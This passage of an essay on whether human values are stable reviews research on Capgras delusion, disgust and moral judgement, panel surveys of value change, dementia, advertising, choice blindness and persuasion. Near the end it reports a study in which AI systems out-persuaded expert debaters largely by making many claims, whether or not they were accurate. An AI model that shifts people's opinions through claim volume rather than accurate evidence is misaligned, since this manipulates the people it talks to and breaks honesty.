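Either version predicts that Capgras patients should sweat no more at familiar faces than at strangers' faces. Electrodes on two fingers can detect tiny changes in sweat, because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Ellis, Young and colleagues tested this prediction on five Capgras patients in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997). Ellis and Lewis report that the patients responded no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, unlike five other psychiatric patients and five healthy people. The Capgras patients reacted normally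 to a loud tone, so their skin responses weren't generally abnormal.

Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS three times and compared him with six students. The familiar faces included his parents and celebrities such as Albert Einstein. The average responses, in microsiemens, were:

| | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| DS, first session | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DS, second session | 0.64 | 0.55 |
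| DS, third session | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Six students | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The difference was statistically significant for five of the six students but in none of DS's sessions. However, DS saw only three to seven familiar faces each time, and his responses in the first session leaned in the normal direction, so he may have had a weak response that the test could not detect. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* notes that the evidence of reduced responses comes from only a handful of case studies.

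DS's parents said that he never took them for impostors on the telephone, though the researchers didn't test this. If the parents were right, he had not forgotten them or lost all feeling for them, and the problem arose only when he saw them. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, by Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, describes the opposite case, a patient with a Capgras delusion for voices. This supports the idea that responses to faces and voices can fail separately. Other reports describe patients who believed that a double had replaced a pet, and *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* describes a case involving both animals and objects.

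A missing feeling does not fully explain the delusion. DS had no delusion about Einstein, although the missing response seemed to affect all familiar faces. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that people expect a warm feeling only from those they are close to, so its absence needs explaining only with those people. But a person could think, "That is my father, and I no longer feel anything when I see him." In 1995 Daniel Tranel and colleagues described patients with damage to the front of the brain who also lacked the normal skin response to familiar faces but did not have the delusion. Most accounts therefore assume a second impairment, in whatever normally leads people to reject far-fetched explanations.

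DS may also have had trouble linking one encounter with a person to the next. When he looked at a series of photographs of one woman, he said they showed two or three different women. Yet he could usually tell whether two photographs shown side by side were of the same person, and he read emotions in faces accurately.

Capgras shows that feelings help people recognise those they love, but not that DS had stopped loving his father. DS suggested that his father might have hired the stranger to look after him, which people would be unlikely to say about someone who no longer mattered to them. Ellis and Lewis describe a British teacher, Alan Davies, who believed after a car crash that his wife had died and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He grieved for his wife and successfully sued the other driver for the distress this belief caused him.

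So the missing feeling gave these men a false belief, which misdirected their caring, as swapping the labels on the two buttons would misdirect the dog owner. This may be little comfort to the relatives, since some patients have been ready to kill the supposed impostor.

DS's father once tried to correct the belief by telling DS that he was the real father and had sent the impostor to China. DS seemed to accept this, but within a week he was saying that the impostor had come back.

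### The copying machine

Capgras patients' reports also count against the claim that people care about the cues themselves. DS's father still looked and behaved exactly as he always had. If DS had cared only about his father's looks and behaviour, the "impostor" should have satisfied him.

In 2008 Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested something similar in healthy children aged 3 to 6. They showed the children a machine made of two boxes. An experimenter put a toy in one box, lights flashed, and an identical toy appeared in the other. A hidden assistant had supplied the second toy, but the children generally believed that the machine could copy things.

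The researchers then offered to copy something of the child's own. Some children had brought a toy or blanket they slept with every night. Several of them refused to let the machine copy it, and most of the others wanted the original back. Children who had brought a toy they were less attached to were much more willing to take the copy. The preference for the original therefore depended on attachment rather than a general dislike of copies.

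A child might still suspect that the machine would get something wrong, such as the smell, and many small children protest when a parent washes their blanket. Hood and Bloom couldn't rule this out because they had no real copy of a child's own toy. So the experiment shows that children want more than something that looks the same, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a copy they believed was perfect.

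In a later experiment, Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Bloom made it look to children as if they had copied a live hamster. Children of about five or six tended to think the second hamster would share the first one's hidden physical features, such as a marble it had swallowed, but were less sure it would know a child's name. If they thought a copy of their grandmother wouldn't remember them either, they would have a reason to reject her that doesn't apply to a copied blanket. That reason is close to the one Kolodny gives for loving a particular person, which is a shared history.

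Cues can still mislead people. If the machine really worked and someone swapped the blankets overnight, a child would probably sleep just as well with the copy, but only because he believed it was his own.

### Disgust and moral judgement

Cues might also influence what people think is right or wrong. In the 2000s several experiments suggested that disgust unconnected with an act could make people condemn it more strongly. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* cites one in which people in dirty surroundings judged moral offences more harshly, and another in which hypnotised people did so when a cue made them feel disgust. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water. Those who had the bitter drink rated acts such as shoplifting as more wrong.

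Such results would count against the view that values are robust, because a bad taste has no bearing on whether shoplifting is wrong. But even where judgements changed, disgust may not have been the cause. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), some people put a hand in imitation vomit and others in ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water made the harshest judgements. In a second experiment, people touching the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, while people with a hand in ice water did the reverse.

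In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies, including unpublished ones, on whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. On average it did, by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. They then corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to favour striking results, by checking whether small studies showed larger effects than large ones. This reduced the effect to −0.01, effectively zero. Such corrections are uncertain, and *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* describes the effect of disgust on moral judgement as an open question.

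Before the correction, Landy and Goodwin had found the largest effects for tastes and smells, and *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* cites this as evidence that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. The bitter drink was therefore a good choice for a larger test. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that 11 research teams had repeated the experiment with a total of 1,137 people. Those who had the bitter drink did not judge the acts more harshly than the others.

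In *No Effect of Weight on Judgments of Importance in the Moral Domain*, Rabelo, Keller and colleagues (2015) tested whether another unrelated cue, holding a heavy clipboard, makes people take moral matters more seriously. It had no significant effect on how seriously they judged offences or how important they thought it was to help. The researchers also found signs of publication bias in earlier work on weight.

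Disgust may still make some people harsher and others more lenient, so that the average hides both effects. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty* reports that pictures of disgusted faces had opposite effects on moral judgements, and on whether people cheated for money, depending on how easily a person is disgusted. If other laboratories can repeat this, it would mean that a passing cue can change what some people do, though not necessarily how much they value honesty.

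## How much values change with age, illness, upheaval and persuasion

Ageing, illness, emigration and advertising can influence someone for years, while a bitter drink or a heavy clipboard can do so for only a few minutes. Psychologists study the slower changes mainly by asking the same people about their values again later.

### How surveys follow values over time

Many researchers use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with different priorities. Respondents rate how similar they are to each person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). In the version described in *Beyond stone and timber*, one item portrays people who find it very important to help those around them. This version covers ten values with 21 items, so most scores depend on only two answers.

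Respondents tend to call almost every value important, so Schwartz recommended subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. The corrected scores show how much someone values helping, for example, compared with their other values. But if someone came to care less about everything by the same amount, their corrected scores would not change.

Rank-order stability and the average can each miss changes that the other picks up, as when four people rate helping others at 25 and again at 45:

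| | At 25 | At 45, everyone rises | At 45, people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Dan | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Rank correlation with age 25 | | 1 | −0.6 |

Some researchers also calculate profile stability, which compares the order of one person's own values at two times.

### What the panels have found

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed a Dutch panel of 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. This is the longest panel described here. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, compared the answers 2,875 Australian adults gave two years apart. Two smaller studies covered the years when values might be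 least settled. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) followed teenagers.

| Panel | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
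| People in their twenties | 4 years, then 4 more | 0.69, then 0.77 on average |
| Australian adults | 2 years | 0.55 on average |
| Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) found values "highly stable" over three years in a national sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The main exception was women's conservation values (tradition, conformity and security), which were most stable at age 50 and less stable at older ages.

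The correlations are hard to compare across panels because the questionnaires differed. The Australians, for example, repeatedly picked the most and least important of five values instead of rating descriptions. Comparisons within a panel are safer. In the Dutch panel, the 12-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.47 for baby boomers. For benevolence, the value closest to concern for others, the correlation among Millennials was 0.25.

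Average values also changed most among the young. As the Dutch Millennials grew older, security and self-direction became more important to them, and power and stimulation became less important. The oldest generation showed no such change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 11 years and describes a shift towards more socially focused values that levels off when people reach their fifties.

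Surveys that question people of different ages only once can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* finds that older people put more weight on conservation and less on openness to change. This may be because they became more cautious with age or because they grew up in more cautious times. The Dutch panel suggests that both explanations are partly right. Millennials valued pleasure more than older people did, and this didn't fade over the 12 years, which points to a difference between generations.

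Lake and colleagues found that values are usually more stable in people who hold them strongly. Among Australians around the 80th percentile for how much they valued wealth, answers two years apart correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.25 among those around the 20th percentile. This may be because people act on the values that matter most to them, which strengthens those values.

Benevolence and security were exceptions. People who rated caring for others highly were no more consistent about it than people who gave it a middling rating. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure makes nearly everyone act kindly, so kind behaviour does less to strengthen a personal commitment. Their sample may also make values look too stable, because fewer than four in ten of those who completed the first survey were in the final analysis, and those who dropped out tended to be younger.

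### Lasting change or passing answers

A correlation of 0.55 may mean that many people changed their values or answered a little carelessly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, developed a way to tell these apart when the same people answer three times.

Suppose two women are asked twice whether people can be trusted. One answers yes, then no, and the other answers no, then yes. If people update their views and keep the new ones, the second woman is more likely to say yes the third time, because her latest answer better reflects her current view. If each woman instead has a settled disposition and her answers vary around it, both are equally likely to say yes, because the order of their earlier answers doesn't matter.

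Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the 2006 to 2014 panels of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating. Views on gay rights were among the exceptions, because many Americans changed their minds in those years and did not change back.

The Dutch figures support the same conclusion. Neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, correlated at about 0.53. If each set of answers had depended only on the set before, the first and last surveys, six intervals apart, would have correlated at about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. They actually correlated at 0.44, so most of the differences between neighbouring surveys must have been temporary. If all of them were, a rough estimate of the correlation between people's underlying values at the start and end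 of the 12 years is 0.44 divided by 0.53, or 0.83.

The American panels don't establish that adults rarely change. Each lasted only four years, too short to detect slow change, and many of the questions were about opinions or habits rather than values. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that researchers using longer panels increasingly find changes after major life transitions.

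### Whether people foresee their own changes

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages expect to change less than they already have, which they called the end-of-history illusion. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. To measure changes in values, they asked some people to rate Schwartz's ten values as they would have ten years earlier, and others to rate them as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds expected their values to change less over the next decade than 40-year-olds remembered theirs changing over the last one.

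The remembered changes may be exaggerated. People like to think they have grown, and a woman of 40 can't easily recall how much she valued tradition at 30. The researchers checked memories of personality change against a ten-year panel, but they had no such check for values.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness. Suppose everyone's rating of tradition will move by one point over ten years, up for half and down for half, and nobody knows which half they are in. Each person's best prediction is no change. Ten years later, all of them correctly report a one-point change, and a researcher would find a large "illusion" although nobody had made a mistake. A better test would ask people how far they expect to move in either direction, then question the same people ten years later.

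### Migration, war and other upheavals

People who choose a new life often already have the values that suit it. In 2014 Anat Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits in training, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values fitted their new surroundings from early on. A survey showing that police officers value order more than other people do would therefore be poor evidence that police work caused the difference. The migrants' values adapted further after the move, more clearly than those of the recruits or students. Migration had changed more of their lives at once, including their language, neighbours and work.

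When values change, they tend to change together. *The structure of intraindividual value change*, which reports four earlier longitudinal studies, found that when one value rises, compatible values usually rise slightly and conflicting ones fall slightly. Someone who comes to care more about power, for instance, is likely to care a little less about the welfare of people in general.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of events ranging from the birth of a child to war. Values shifted by about 0.33 standard deviations on average, but the passing of time alone was associated with shifts of similar size. For benevolence and universalism, for example, the shifts were 0.37 for time and 0.32 for all events together. The figures for emigration were lower, at about 0.2. The review didn't test the direction of change, and results varied so much between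 studies that the overall average means little.

War and terrorism had the largest effect, a shift of 0.94 standard deviations in conservation values, but this estimate came from only three samples that mixed children with adults. Even if the shift is real, people may put safety first only while they lack it and return to their old priorities in peacetime. Researchers would have to keep surveying people for years after a war to find out.

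### What dementia takes away

Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain, often before the age of 65. Loss of sympathy or empathy is one of the early signs doctors look for in its behavioural form. A man who was devoted to his wife may show no reaction when she tells him that she is seriously ill. Mario Mendez and colleagues found in 2005 that patients could tell right from wrong about as well as other people, but responded differently to dilemmas that normally arouse strong feelings.

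Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first. Patients find it harder to work out what other people are thinking, but they often still respond to other people's feelings. In 2013 Virginia Sturm and colleagues reported that people with Alzheimer's caught other people's emotions more readily than healthy people of similar age. But they had asked relatives how upset patients became in tense situations, which is closer to personal distress than to concern for others.

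In a 2015 study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols examined which losses make someone seem a different person. They asked 248 relatives and other carers of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys the ability to move. Carers of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient was no longer the same person, followed by carers of people with Alzheimer's. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and kindness predicted this feeling best. Memory loss had little effect once the researchers took moral change into account.

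The carers were describing how the patient seemed to them. A wife whose husband has stopped being kind to her may say that he is "not the man I married" partly because the marriage has got worse. Other experiments suggest that people see a change for the worse as a greater break in identity than an equal change for the better. So the study is good evidence that people treat moral character as central to who someone is, but weaker evidence about what the patients still valued.

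Frontotemporal dementia is an imperfect test of Byrnes's claim that concern fades once other people's pain no longer feels bad. Patients lose that reaction, and often the concern too, but the disease also damages the brain areas people use to plan and to control their impulses, and it keeps spreading. A patient might stop visiting his sister because he no longer minds whether she is lonely, or because he can no longer organise a visit.

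The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that people with Alzheimer's can go on valuing things after losing much of their memory. She was replying to Ronald Dworkin, who held that doctors should generally follow the wishes a patient expressed while well, even if the patient now seems content and would want something else. He thought people with advanced dementia could no longer grasp their lives as a whole, and so could not judge what makes those lives good.

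Jaworska thought valuing requires less than this. Someone who values a thing believes it is worth wanting, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and often measures themselves by how well they live up to it. A person can do all of this without remembering last year. One of her examples is a patient known as Dr B, whom the psychologist Steven Sabat studied. His memory was badly damaged, but he was proud to take part in Sabat's research and thought it much more worthwhile than the games at his day centre.

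One experiment gives Jaworska's argument some support. In 2014 Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues showed sad and happy films to 17 people with Alzheimer's. The patients soon forgot most of what they had seen, but the sadness or happiness lasted for up to half an hour. This shows that a response can outlast the memory of what caused it, although a lingering mood is not a value. A grandmother who can't name her granddaughter may still be glad she came and want good things for her. Jaworska accepted that the ability to value also disappears eventually, so her argument applies mostly to the earlier and middle stages of the disease.

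### The diamond ring

Critics of Turner's argument cited the diamond engagement ring, advertisers' best-known success, as an example of a manufactured desire. Advertisers can work on a campaign for decades. The mining company De Beers hired the American agency N. W. Ayer in 1938, and the slogan "A Diamond Is Forever" followed in 1947. The campaign began in 1967 in Japan, where diamond engagement rings were not customary. According to the journalist Edward Jay Epstein, fewer than 5% of engaged Japanese women received a diamond ring that year, and about 60% did by 1981.

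Advertising was probably not the only cause. Japan grew much richer in those years, and many couples were taking up Western wedding customs. In the United States, the legal scholar Margaret Brinig noticed that demand for diamonds began to rise around 1935, before the campaign, as states were abolishing a woman's right to sue a man who broke off an engagement. Without that right, an expensive ring gave a woman some security if her fiancé left.

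The campaign evidently helped change what people bought, and the custom has lasted for generations, but it is less clear that anybody acquired a new value. Couples already cared about love, commitment and what the neighbours thought, and they learned from the advertisements to express all this with a diamond. The critics were right that few buyers care about the crystal for its own sake. Many American couples now choose laboratory-grown diamonds, which are chemically the same and much cheaper, so scarcity can't be essential to all of them. Yet a desire that began with an advertisement can become an attachment to one particular object, as when a widow refuses to swap her ring for a better one because her husband gave it to her.

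### Reversing a moral opinion

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold moral opinions. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues. As each person turned the survey page, a patch of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed new ones underneath. Two statements now meant the opposite of the originals, but the person's ratings were still beside them, so someone who had agreed that an act was wrong appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable.

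The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, an effect called choice blindness, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

Some may have been too polite to object, or may have misread the statement. But later work by the same group on political attitudes found that people who had accepted a false answer and argued for it still leaned towards it a week later. The trick can therefore change an opinion for at least several days, but this doesn't show that people would as easily give up something they act on. Someone might not notice that their answer about government surveillance had been reversed, but they would probably notice if the same were done to an answer about whether they cared what happened to their children.

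### Persuasion by conversation

In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks to voters on their doorsteps, listens without judging, tells a personal story and asks for one in return, for instance about a time when others treated the voter badly for being different. The first famous result, published in 2014, was based on fabricated data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who helped expose the fraud, then ran their own experiment with 501 voters in Miami. They found in 2016 that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

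In 2020 they reported three larger experiments with nearly 7,000 voters. Conversations that included an exchange of stories had small effects that lasted for months, while conversations that relied on arguments alone had no lasting effect. The canvassers changed voters' opinions about a group of people largely by appealing to something the voters already knew and cared about, namely that it hurts to be judged.

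AI systems can now change opinions more than skilled people can, at least in writing. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

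The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so people were not responding only to good evidence.

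Most of the effect wore off. Among the 2,782 people the researchers questioned again after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

Another experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When people made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues changed an opinion slightly for ten months and a small choice for one day, but they did not measure whether anyone came to care more about children.

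Changing an opinion may do little to the values behind it. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tracked values alongside attitudes to marriage, income equality, foreigners and euthanasia. Values seemed to influence later attitudes more than attitudes influenced later values, though both effects were small. The persuasion experiments all involved one or a few conversations with strangers. No experiment has tested what happens to a person's values when they talk to the same friend, preacher or chatbot every day for five years.

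### If people could remake themselves

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in the July 2022 exchange that human values look stable only because nobody has yet been able to rewrite their own motives at will.

Turner answered with a thought experiment in which he could choose from a range of pills, each of which would give him different values, and could understand exactly what each would do. He thought that he and most other people would not pick a pill that left them with values almost completely unlike their present ones, because they would use their present values to make the choice, much as people do when they decline to try heroin.

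There is some evidence that people are wary of such pills. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young adults which abilities they would be willing to improve with a drug. They were much more reluctant to improve their kindness or empathy than their alertness or memory, and were least willing to change traits they saw as fundamental to who they were. People do want to change some things about themselves, such as becoming more outgoing or better organised, but these wishes usually come from values they already have.

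Turner's reply works less well if the change comes in small steps. Suppose a hypothetical pill relieves a woman's anxiety for a year but makes her care 5% less about other people. She might accept it, and accept another a year later, when she cares slightly less. After 20 pills, she would have about 36% (0.95²⁰) of her original concern left. She would have refused a single pill with that effect. To protect herself, she would have to foresee the cumulative effect and set a limit while she still cares enough to keep to it.

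Armstrong conceded that he had first put the point badly, and gave contraception as a better example. People once wanted sex and children more or less as a bundle. Contraception let them have one without the other, and many now say their true values never changed. Armstrong thought they came to this view afterwards. If asked beforehand whether sex without children would preserve what they cared about, people would have given mixed answers, and some still say no.

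Turner denied that people who use contraception are tampering with their own rewards. He thought the desires for sex and for children had probably formed separately, from different past rewards, in which case contraception let people act on one without destroying the other. That seems right for couples who put off having children and go on wanting them. But as Armstrong pointed out, anyone who says in hindsight that their real values survived a change is judging with the values they have now. It would help to ask people before a change which outcomes they would regard as a loss, and to record their answers.

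Even that requires people to know what they are choosing, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes they can't. Her main example is having a first child. Until it happens, a woman can't know what it will be like to love that particular child, and the experience may also change what she wants. So she can't choose by imagining both lives and seeing which she prefers. Turner's thought experiment assumes that he understands each pill, but Paul thinks such understanding is impossible in these cases.

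Critics reply that if most parents with similar temperaments and circumstances are glad they had children, a person has some reason to expect the same. Paul answers that a woman who decided purely on such figures would be ignoring her own view of her future in a choice that ought to be hers. Instead, Paul suggests, people can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The figures are also flawed because parents judge parenthood after coming to love their children, and most of them can't seriously wish those children away.

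Declining the change doesn't solve the problem either. A woman who decides not to have a child will also spend the next 20 years with people she hasn't met yet, and she can't know which of them she will come to love.
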